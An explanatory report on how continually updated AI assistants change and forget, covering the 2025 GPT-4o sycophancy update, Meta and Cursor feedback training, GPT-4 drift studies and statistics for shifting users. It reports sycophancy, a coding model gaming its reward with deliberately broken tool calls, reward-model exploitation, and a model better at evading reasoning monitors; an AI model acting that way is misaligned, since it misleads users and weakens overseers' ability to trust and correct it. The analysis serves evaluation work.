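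Exams need to continue well past the second update. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes training a model over repeated rounds to absorb new information, without user feedback. In one version, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 35.1% in the second round, then fell to 6.7% in the third. In another, accuracy was highest after the fourth and final round, at 36.5%, but the number of distinct outputs per 100 had fallen from 64 to 5. A fixed exam that measured only accuracy would detect the drop in the first version but not the loss of variety in the second.

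Repeated runs matter because runs of the same experiment can end with very different scores. In Kongsilp's experiment with the second reader, the average score on day 14 was 22.5, but no run ended near it. Plotting each run separately shows this split. If 60% of runs collapse, a researcher who does only one run has a 40% chance of seeing no collapse, while five runs reduce that chance to about 1%.

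A run with true outcomes shows how well the training loop works when the feedback is right. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses the same idea for agents with frozen weights. It gives them a correct verdict after each task so that noisy feedback can't be confused with an inability to learn. As in the shorter experiments, the comparison also needs an assistant that receives no updates, and it needs matched training, which here means the same number of lessons and the same retries.

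To test safety, the fixed exam should include pairs of requests that differ only in what they reveal about the user. Williams and colleagues' model gave different advice to a gullible user and an independent one with nearly identical problems. Testing only the independent user would have missed this difference.

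## What is known from assistants in public use

The best-known case of user feedback making a public assistant worse is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Meta and Cursor have also described how they train on users' reactions, and outside researchers have tracked ChatGPT's behaviour. Unlike the simulations, these accounts involve real users, but they show much more clearly that behaviour changed than why it did.

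### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two posts on the incident.

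The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations, and used newer data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

An invented example shows how changes that pass tests separately can fail together. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.4w and 0.7 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w passes 0.6. Two changes that each add 0.4 to the weight would leave the honest answer ahead when tested alone but put the flattering one ahead when combined.

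Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

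The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI's A/B measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but here the users themselves were at risk.

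OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

### What the case leaves open

Neither post gives a score for sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was. They also cannot tell how much of it came from the ratings, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update trained without them. It is also unclear how much more this update relied on ratings than earlier ones did. The first post describes ratings as a normal part of training, while the second describes an additional reward that this update introduced.

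The case may not involve forgetting. OpenAI says that its training starts from a pretrained model and that each update involves new post-training. If the April version also started from a pretrained model, it had no earlier restraint to forget and just learned from a different mix of rewards. If OpenAI instead trained the previous version further, the new mix could still have taught it a different balance without accidentally overwriting anything. In either case, the obvious remedy is to change the weights on the rewards.

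OpenAI has since published sycophancy results for newer models in its GPT-5 system card, the safety report released with the model. On fixed prompts, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145 (lower is better). In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, so the improvement was not confined to the test prompts. But the comparison used the latest GPT-4o, not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn.

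### Varying the weight on approval

Meta's experiment with heart emojis comes much closer to isolating the effect of approval. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on the reward for hearts. They gave each version to a random group of Meta AI users, with at least a million prompts per group.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
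|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users had often given hearts to friendly goodbyes, so the models learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes did so at every turn, even in reply to gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions, although one gained three times as many hearts as the other. A developer therefore can't estimate the loss of safety from the gain in approval. The helpfulness and safety scores come from reward models, so they don't measure how many harmful requests each version answered.

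The gain in hearts at the lower weight is uncertain. Hearts are so rare that, even with a million prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues assigned users to versions but treated every prompt as independent, even though a user who likes giving hearts may give several.

Han and colleagues also found that their reward model predicted live reactions. Across ten candidate models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. But they had not trained those ten models to maximize the score. A model trained to do so can raise its score by saying goodbye, so they advise using the reward model only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

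### Rewards based on what programmers do

Cursor's rewards depend largely on what programmers do with the code its models write, and working code is harder to fake than a likable manner. Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Cursor's Composer assistant, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Composer still learned to exploit loopholes. The developers at first discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

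Cursor can release a version every five hours, so small losses could add up quickly if its pre-release tests only require each version to match the one before it. A loss of 0.1 points per release would pass as noise, but at four releases a day it would reach 12 points in a month. Testing against a fixed older version as well would catch this. The company's post shows what improved but doesn't include the scores from these tests, so readers can't see what declined.

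Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes an even faster cycle for the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified form of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average:

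0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. This is useful to a programmer who dislikes interruptions, but it doesn't mean the suggestions themselves became 28% better.

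A model can also raise its acceptance rate by making only easy suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta has published an unusually long record of updates for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. In week-long A/B tests, seven of those eight increased how often and how much people used the characters.

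Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored that version's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from public users, the highest win rate of any version, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, use per active person fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. That threshold is based on a single failure, but comparing win rates across two sources of prompts seems sensible whatever the exact threshold.

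Meta also compared version 7 with the Llama model of the same size. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard maths test, compared with 68.0% for Llama, and 66.6% on one coding test, compared with 86.0%. General knowledge fell less, from 83.6% to 79.5%. Scores fell even though Meta mixed Llama's own fine-tuning and preference data into the training, which is a form of replay. Public feedback didn't cause these losses, because version 7 preceded the public launch. The drop in competition maths may also matter little to people chatting with a fictional character.

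The account includes a performance matrix for the reward model, but not for the characters themselves. Meta retrained the reward model as each new batch of human preferences arrived and tested every version on every batch. Each entry in the matrix is the percentage of pairs on which the model agreed with the human choice.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
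|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Backward transfer is the average of +1.7, +1.4 and +2.9, or +2.0 points, so there was no forgetting. However, each version was trained on all the data collected so far (joint retraining). The entries above the diagonal are more worrying, because a reward model trained only on data up to September scored 55.8% to 57.5% on the later batches, where chance is 50%. A company that kept using an old reward model would be training its assistant with a model that agreed with its current annotators only slightly more often than chance.

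### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the results seemed to confirm the complaints. In the first version of the study, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

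Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, and they tried 500 composite numbers instead. They found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. Neither version was really checking. The March version would often list the possible factors and then give an answer without dividing by any of them. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the test gave no evidence that it had lost an ability, because it did not have the ability in March.

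Chen and colleagues then revised their study to include 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, so the March version appeared to do much better than guessing. Much of that apparent advantage probably came from the choice of composites. They were drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed such clues by using only products of two primes and excluding any with a factor below 30. A program that called a number composite only if it ended in an even digit or a 5 would score about 84% on the revised test, as GPT-4 did in March. GPT-4 may not have worked that way, but its score doesn't show that it could test for primes.

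The share of primes in the test matters just as much. The next table shows what GPT-4 would have scored on different mixtures of primes and composites, assuming that the March version still recognised 97.6% of primes in the revised test. On that assumption, the March version got 70.4% of the composites right.

| Share of primes in the test | March score | June score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (first version of the study) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
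| 50% (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 11% (numbers picked at random from the range) | 73.4% | 89.1% |
| 0% | 70.4% | 99.8% |

GPT-4 got much worse between March and June according to the first row and improved according to the third, even though its answers to any given number are the same in every row. Publishing separate scores for primes and composites would have prevented this confusion, just as publishing attack success rate (ASR) alongside over-refusal does in safety evaluations.

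Formatting caused a similar dispute over code. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70% between versions. So GPT-4 had become better at these problems but worse at following the instruction to write only code. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly point out that this distinction doesn't help a user whose software has stopped working.

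GPT-4 gave direct answers to 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a well-known trick for getting around refusals, the figure fell from 78% to 31%, so its safety appears to have improved. The share of opinion-poll questions it answered also fell, from 97.6% to 22.1%, which OpenAI may well have intended. It often declined these on the grounds that an AI has no personal opinions.

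### Comparisons in system cards

OpenAI now compares new models with their predecessors in its system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol across its tests of safe answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in web pages and other outside content, up from 96.23% for Sol.

The card also reports a decline in how well OpenAI can monitor the reasoning its models write before they answer. Astra is better than Sol at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the tests instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often it would do so unprompted. Even so, averaging safety scores would hide this kind of decline.

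Some of the gains are hard to interpret because of how OpenAI chose its test prompts. It built its main safety benchmark around requests that existing models were not yet handling well, and one set of attacks was designed to beat earlier GPT models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 100 of 10,000 requests, and 60 of those failures are the same. On a test made up of the old model's 100 failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 40%, although they are equally safe overall. The test would also leave out the 40 requests that only the new model fails, which are the ones that would count as forgetting. OpenAI's benchmark isn't that extreme, and the company warns that its error rates don't represent ordinary use. To detect forgetting, a test also needs plenty of requests that the old model handled well.

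Comparing scores across several cards is even riskier. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions of those models. It has retired two tests of resistance to hidden instructions because recent models nearly always pass. It also corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because of a configuration error.

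Astra is a new model, so its card is more about replacing a model than updating one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) is closer to what a study of forgetting needs. It covers an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI developed the update with more than 170 mental health experts, and it reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI compared the 15 August and 3 October versions on disallowed content and on new tests, such as one for emotional reliance. The results resemble two rows of a performance matrix. The new tests measure what the update was meant to improve, so any forgetting would have to appear in the older categories.

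### What outsiders can measure

Anyone with access to an assistant can send it the same prompts before and after an update and count the answers that changed. *ChatLog* (2023) did this for ChatGPT daily and monthly, using questions from 21 benchmarks. Frequent testing helps to date a change, and repeat runs help to rule out noise. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions changed between March and June. When they ran each version twice, only 2.8% and 7.0% of answers changed, so most of the change between March and June was not noise.

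Explaining a change is much harder than detecting one, and *ChatLog* explicitly doesn't try. In April 2025, an outsider testing ChatGPT every day might have seen the flattery decrease on Sunday night and again over the next two days, but couldn't have told from the answers that the first decrease came from a new system prompt and the second from restoring an older model. Tests run through the developer interface may also bypass the system prompt and memory that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

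| Question | What an outsider can do | What only the developer can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Did behaviour change? | Repeat a frozen test set | Test every version, including unreleased ones |
| Did the weights change? | Infer it at best | Compare the saved models directly |
| Did the feedback cause it? | Very little | Retrain the same version without the feedback |
| Was it forgetting or conflict? | Check whether a different prompt brings the behaviour back | Compare replay with joint retraining |
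| How many users did it affect? | Collect complaints and shared conversations | Count cases in the logs |

Developers' logs matter most for measuring harm to small groups. Outsiders can invent vulnerable users and test how the assistant treats them, but they don't know how many real vulnerable users there are or what they write to the assistant.

Outsiders also have to test the old version before the update arrives, because it may soon disappear. In 2023, OpenAI kept dated versions available for only a few months. Saving complete answers is safer than saving only scores, because researchers can regrade the answers if a test turns out to be flawed. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and answers, which let Narayanan and Kapoor see that the March version was listing possible factors without checking them.

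## Measuring forgetting when the users change

When a developer compares users' ratings from before and after an update, the users and their requests will have changed too. The average rating can therefore fall even if the assistant has forgotten nothing, or rise even if the assistant has become worse for some users. To measure forgetting in public use, the developer has to separate changes in the model from changes in who uses it and what they ask for.

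### Four shifts

An average rating can move for four reasons besides a change in the model.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Who uses the assistant | Burmese speakers join, and the average falls because the assistant was never good at Burmese |
| Requests | What people ask | People want more images and fewer emails, and images are harder to get right |
| Judgements | How people rate a given answer | People get used to good answers and become harder to please |
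| Feedback | Who bothers to give a rating | A more visible thumbs-down button attracts more complaints |

These shifts often happen together, but each can happen alone. A programmer who starts asking for recipes changes the requests without changing the users. A company that grades answers with an automated judge avoids the problems with judgements and feedback, as long as the judge stays the same. But if it grades live conversations, the score still depends on who is asking and what they want.

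### How ChatGPT's users have changed

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in March 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September 2026. Even if every earlier user had stayed, 58% of the later users would be new. If use per person and the rate of harmful answers had stayed the same, ChatGPT would also now give 2.4 times as many harmful answers.

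*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and two universities, gives the most detailed account of these users. Among users with a typically masculine or feminine first name, the share with a masculine one fell from about 80% in the months after the November 2022 launch to 48% by June 2025. The population has kept changing since. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). People over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country, and their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia (OpenAI, *From asking to doing*, 2026).

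Requests changed a great deal as well. The table gives each type's approximate share of messages.

| Type of request | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found that this rise came mainly from existing users changing what they asked, rather than from new users with different habits. The non-work share among the earliest users closely followed the share among all users. A developer who tracked only who the users were would have missed most of this shift.

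Satisfaction seems to have improved over roughly the same period. The researchers used a language model to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in each user's next message. Among messages that clearly showed one or the other, the satisfied share rose from about 75% in late 2024 to more than 80% by July 2025.

Changes in what people asked for can explain at most a small part of the rise. People were more satisfied when they asked for information or advice than when they wanted the assistant to produce something, and requests for information or advice grew from about 46% of messages to 52%. Even if these requests got good verdicts 20 percentage points more often than the rest, this growth would add only about 1 point to the average. The rest of the rise could come from better models, other changes in the requests or more generous users. The measure is also rough, since the language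 model agreed with human labellers only slightly more often than it would have by chance.

The ratings that users volunteered, 86% of which were thumbs-up, are no easier to interpret. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave a rating, 86% of users were satisfied. If dissatisfied users were twice as likely to leave one, the figure would be 92%, and if they were half as likely, 75%. Redesigning the rating button could change these response rates, and with them the share of thumbs-up, without changing anyone's opinion.

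### Averages that mislead

Suppose an assistant scores 90 with programmers and 70 with students, both before and after an update. Meanwhile students grow from 20% to 50% of its users. The average score falls by 6 points with no forgetting:

Before: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86

After: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80

A change in the mix can also hide a loss. Now suppose programmers and students start out equal in number, and the update lowers the students' score from 70 to 60. Over the same period, programmers grow to 80% of users:

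Before: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80

After: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84

The average rises by 4 points although the assistant got worse for students and no better for programmers. To separate the two effects, the developer multiplies each change in score by the group's average share, and each change in share by the group's average score:

Effect of the model: 0.35 × (60 − 70) = −3.5

Effect of the mix: 0.3 × 90 − 0.3 × 65 = +7.5

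The two add up to the 4-point rise. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 for comparing rates between populations.

The effect of −3.5 for the model depends on using the average of the old and new user mixes. With the old mix the effect is −5, and with the new mix it is −2. The old mix is probably the better choice for a study of forgetting, because it describes the people the assistant served before the update. Whichever mix the developer uses, it should report the students' 10-point loss separately.

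The average can rise even when every group's score falls. If the scores had fallen to 88 for programmers and 68 for students, with the same change in the mix of users, the average would also have risen from 80 to 84. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The calculation doesn't show why the mix of users changed. Students may have left because the assistant had become worse for them, and their departure would then be counted as a gain in the +7.5. A developer can check by giving the old and new versions to random groups of users and comparing how many students stay in each.

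### Testing both models on both sets of prompts

That decomposition requires the developer to know who is a student. Crossed testing doesn't. The developer saves one random sample of prompts from before the update and another from after it, then runs both models on both samples. In the example, the results would be:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 80 | 86 |
| **New model** | 75 | 84 |

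Within a column only the model changes, so the update lowered the score by 5 points on the old prompts and 2 on the new ones, an average of 3.5, the same as before. Within a row only the prompts change, and the new prompts are easier for both models. The company's ordinary monitoring would have shown only the 80 and the 84.

Real conversations complicate the test because many messages make sense only after the earlier ones. If a developer feeds the new model an old conversation, the earlier replies come from the old model, and the new model might have led the conversation in a different direction. Using only opening messages avoids this problem but leaves out harm that builds up over several turns.

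Prompts also depend on the assistant that received them. People who learn that an assistant refuses medical questions stop asking, so a sample from that period will contain few medical questions. Chatterji and colleagues saw a large spike in requests for media in April 2025, after OpenAI had released new image tools. An older model without those tools would do badly on such prompts, so including them would make the update look better than it was for people who only wanted help with writing. Reporting results separately for each type of request would show the difference.

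### Why past judgements are harder to repeat

We can run a saved model on an old prompt again, but we can't find out how users in 2024 would have rated an answer written in 2026. Many of those users have left, and those who stayed have two more years' experience of what an assistant can do. Their old ratings don't help much, because each one applies only to the answer the user saw, not to a new model's answer to the same prompt.

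A developer can compare the old and new models fairly by today's standards by showing current users unlabeled answers from both, side by side. To find out whether the standards have changed, the developer can save some pairs of answers and ask people to choose between them again every few months. If 60% preferred the longer answer in 2024 and 45% do in 2026, the answers can't explain the drop, because they are identical. Asking the same people both times also rules out a change in who is judging, though people who stay on a panel for two years may not be typical.

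Another option is to train a reward model on the old ratings, freeze it and use it to score new answers. It approximates the old standards but becomes unreliable when new answers no longer resemble those it was trained on. The September 2024 version of Meta's reward model for its AI characters did little better than chance on later choices, but this result alone doesn't show whether people's standards had changed or the prompts and answers had.

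### Reweighting and its cost

A developer who knows which group each prompt came from can reweight the results instead. Each prompt's weight is its group's desired share divided by that group's actual share of the sample. If the sample is 80% programmers and 20% students but should represent an even mix, each programmer's prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each student's prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

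The new average is noisier, because a fifth of the prompts now determines half of the result. For 1,000 prompts, the standard estimate of the loss is:

Effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 1,000² ÷ (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

If scores vary equally in both groups, the reweighted average is about as precise as an average over 640 ordinary prompts, and its standard error is 25% larger than it would be with 1,000. Reweighting loses much more precision when one group is small. If only 10 of the 1,000 prompts came from students, the same correction would leave the equivalent of about 40 prompts, and half the result would depend on those 10. Collecting more prompts from students would be a much better use of the developer's time.

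Weights also correct only for what the developer has recorded. Weighting ChatGPT's users in June 2025 by sign-up date wouldn't have restored the previous year's share of work messages, because long-standing users had changed their habits too. The developer would also have to weight by type of request, but ten groups of users and ten types of request make 100 combinations, many with hardly any prompts.

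### New groups and ageing tests

Reweighting can't help with a group that the old sample doesn't contain. According to OpenAI, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown the most in relative terms since July 2023 among languages with at least a million active users. If a test set from 2023 has no Burmese prompts, reweighting it can't measure forgetting in Burmese.

Poor answers in Burmese don't show that an updated assistant has forgotten anything, because the old model may have been worse. To find out, the developer has to run the old model on the new users' prompts. If the new model scores 60 and the old one 55, the assistant is weak in Burmese but improving. If the old one scores 70, an update damaged an ability that few people were using at the time. The developer needs to keep the old model to make this comparison, because its earlier scores don't cover the new prompts.

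A frozen test set, the usual protection against changing prompts, becomes less representative every year. One drawn from ChatGPT's messages in July 2024 would give writing 50% more weight than it deserved a year later, and would contain few requests for images. Some correct answers go out of date. Published questions may end up in training data, and people find new ways to ask for harmful help, so an assistant can become less safe while its score on an old test holds steady.

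The developer can keep the old set and add a new, dated one each year, testing at least two versions of the assistant on each. Suppose version 2 scores 2 points below version 1 on the 2025 set, and version 3 scores 1 point above version 2 on the 2026 set. Adding these differences gives an estimated change of −1 point over both updates. Statistical offices link price indexes similarly when people's shopping changes. However, the errors accumulate. If each link has an independent standard error of 1 point, a chain of 12 links has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Running the oldest saved version on the newest set avoids this accumulation.

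### Privacy limits on group data

Dividing results by group requires personal information that companies often don't have and perhaps shouldn't collect. OpenAI doesn't ask for its users' gender, so its researchers infer it from first names and leave out ambiguous ones. They have ages only for users who gave them. Chatterji and colleagues never read messages, and their data partner released results by occupation only for groups of at least 100 users. As a result, the researchers could rank only one work activity for people in legal jobs. Their message samples exclude people under 18, people who opted out of training on their messages, and deleted conversations.

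These precautions protect users, but they can hide a loss. Suppose two groups of equal size score 90 and 60, and inferring group from names puts 10% of people in the wrong one. The measured scores will be 87 and 63, so a gap of 30 points looks like 24. A minimum group size matters less for precision than for detecting rare, severe harm, such as the encouragement of drug use that a small minority of users received in simulated experiments. Small groups' scores are imprecise anyway, since even with 100 people a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

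European law adds restrictions on data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. A company can instead recruit volunteers who agree to describe themselves and test the assistant. It can also test how the assistant handles statements about different groups, which needs no information about users.

### Safety losses that differ between social groups

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, used tests of this second kind. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B model on a safety task and then on ordinary questions, using a little over 2,000 examples for most tasks. In one safety task, adapted from the ToxiGen dataset, the model had to decide whether statements about 13 social groups were toxic. In another, BBQ, it answered questions designed to draw out stereotypes in nine categories, such as age and religion. In the third, SaFeRDialogues,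 it had to respond well after someone objected to an unsafe remark.

The table shows how many percentage points each safety score fell, averaged over three training runs.

| Safety task | After school science questions | After CommonsenseQA | After CommonsenseQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.9 | 4.0 | 38.1 |
| BBQ | 43.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| SaFeRDialogues | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

In all nine pairs, when the researchers reversed the training order, the ordinary skill fell by less than the safety skill had. The shared question format may explain part of the damage. Questions in CommonsenseQA 2.0 have two possible answers, like those in the ToxiGen task, and after training on them the model judged toxicity correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

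To see whether some groups lost more than others, Ung and colleagues defined:

Biased forgetting of a group = fall in accuracy for that group − fall in accuracy overall

The largest gap between the worst-affected group's loss and the overall loss was 10.1 points, on ToxiGen after training on CommonsenseQA 2.0. Overall accuracy fell by 38.1 points, and accuracy for the worst-affected group fell by about 48. Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims after all three later tasks, and those about Jewish people and Native Americans were also among the five worst affected. Accuracy falls whether the model overlooks abuse or flags harmless remarks, so these figures don't show which error became more common.

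If the 4,455 test statements are split equally among the 13 groups, each group has about 340. With groups of that size, the worst could easily appear 5 points worse than average by chance, even if all had lost equally. The observed 10-point difference is probably too large to be chance alone, but it may exaggerate the true difference.

The groups ranked in a fairly similar order after different later tasks. This is evidence of a real effect, but it is weakened because the comparisons started from the same safety-trained model. If that model's starting score for one group was high by chance, that group would appear to lose more each time. The ranking also depends on the test. Religion was among the least affected categories on BBQ, but statements about Muslims fared worst on ToxiGen.

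Retraining with 5% of the original safety data nearly restored the lost accuracy. A developer who does this should still check accuracy for each group, since the average can recover while one group's does not.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The model dates from 2023, had no chat training and was trained on only one later task. The groups are those mentioned in the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would have served users in those groups. The formula is still useful because it works with any test that records a group for each item.

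### Training on preferences that change

Ordinary preference training gives people's old choices the same weight as their recent ones, even when they have changed their minds. If 100 older comparisons favour long answers by 80 to 20 and 100 recent ones favour short answers by the same margin, the totals are tied and the model learns no preference for either.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO to this problem by giving older comparisons less weight:

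Loss = sum over comparisons of γ^age × DPO loss

Age is the number of time steps since the person made the choice, counting the latest data as 0, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Values of γ near 1 give almost ordinary DPO. If the older comparisons in the example get a weight of 0.1, the weighted share in favour of short answers is (80 + 0.1 × 20)/110, or about 75%.

Discounting, like reweighting, reduces the effective sample size. With γ = 0.9 and weekly steps, a comparison loses half its weight in about seven weeks. If the company collects the same amount of feedback each week, the effective sample size never exceeds about 19 weeks' worth, no matter how many years of feedback it has. A higher γ makes the estimate less noisy but slower to reflect a real change.

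The mathematical guarantees assume that preferences change by a limited amount in total, although the change can be sudden. The method also assumes that people's judgements change but their requests don't. Son and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed DPO when preferences changed and matched it when they didn't. But they simulated the changes, for instance by switching reward models partway through the data or by using the opinions of different groups of people.

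Using different groups to simulate change reveals a weakness, because the dated comparisons look the same whether users change their minds or different users start giving feedback. If people who like long answers stop giving feedback and people who like short ones start, the method would discount the preference for long answers, even though the people who hold it still use the assistant and still want long answers. A developer would have to weight for changes in who gives feedback before discounting older comparisons.

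A safety example's age is also a poor indicator of its value. At γ = 0.9, a refusal example from a year ago would get about 1/200 the weight of one from this week, so training on this loss would make the model more likely to forget it.

### Outdated preferences and forgotten ones

If an update makes an assistant stop following an old preference, backward transfer is negative whether or not any users still hold that preference. Interpreting the score therefore requires evidence about what users currently prefer.

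| | Assistant still follows the preference | Assistant no longer follows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Users still hold it** | Retained | Forgotten |
| **Users no longer hold it** | Outdated | Successfully updated |

Researchers disagree about which preferences an assistant should follow when people change. Son and colleagues prioritize current preferences. They cite Carroll and colleagues, who describe several possible goals, including following the preferences a person had at one privileged moment and following those the person had at the start. Son and colleagues note that their own method mixes these two goals, because a model trained on today's preferences will serve people whose preferences have since changed.

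The case for following present preferences is that an assistant exists to help the people using it now, and they shouldn't have to put up with long answers because other people liked them in 2024. The main objection is that the assistant itself may have changed users' preferences. People who spend months with a flattering assistant may come to find honest criticism rude, and training on their new ratings would then reinforce an effect of the earlier training. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed that users can favour a flattering version at first, but it didn't show that the flattery changed what they wanted.

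A company could test this by giving two versions of the assistant to random groups of users for several months, then asking both groups which answer they prefer in each of the same saved pairs. If both groups have come to prefer shorter answers, the cause probably lies outside the assistant, and the old preference is out of date. If only the group with the more flattering version has come to like flattery more, the assistant has probably shaped that preference, and its users' approval is weak evidence that the change is good for them.

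Sometimes nobody has changed their mind, but the people who hold the older preference have become a smaller share of the users. Calling their preference obsolete would be a mistake. For something like length or tone, the company can offer a setting instead of choosing one preference for everyone.

Some critics doubt that ratings should decide such questions at all. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback features in chatbots, argues that companies should focus less on matching outputs to specific users' preferences and more on discussing the purpose of these systems with the different groups they affect. This argument is strong when an answer affects people who never use the assistant, since neither old nor new ratings include their views.

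Safety rules set by the provider should hold even when the users change. A rule against forging references, for example, protects landlords and employers, so it still applies when users stop approving of it. Training data on such rules shouldn't be given less weight as it ages, and tests of whether the assistant follows them shouldn't depend on the mix of users.

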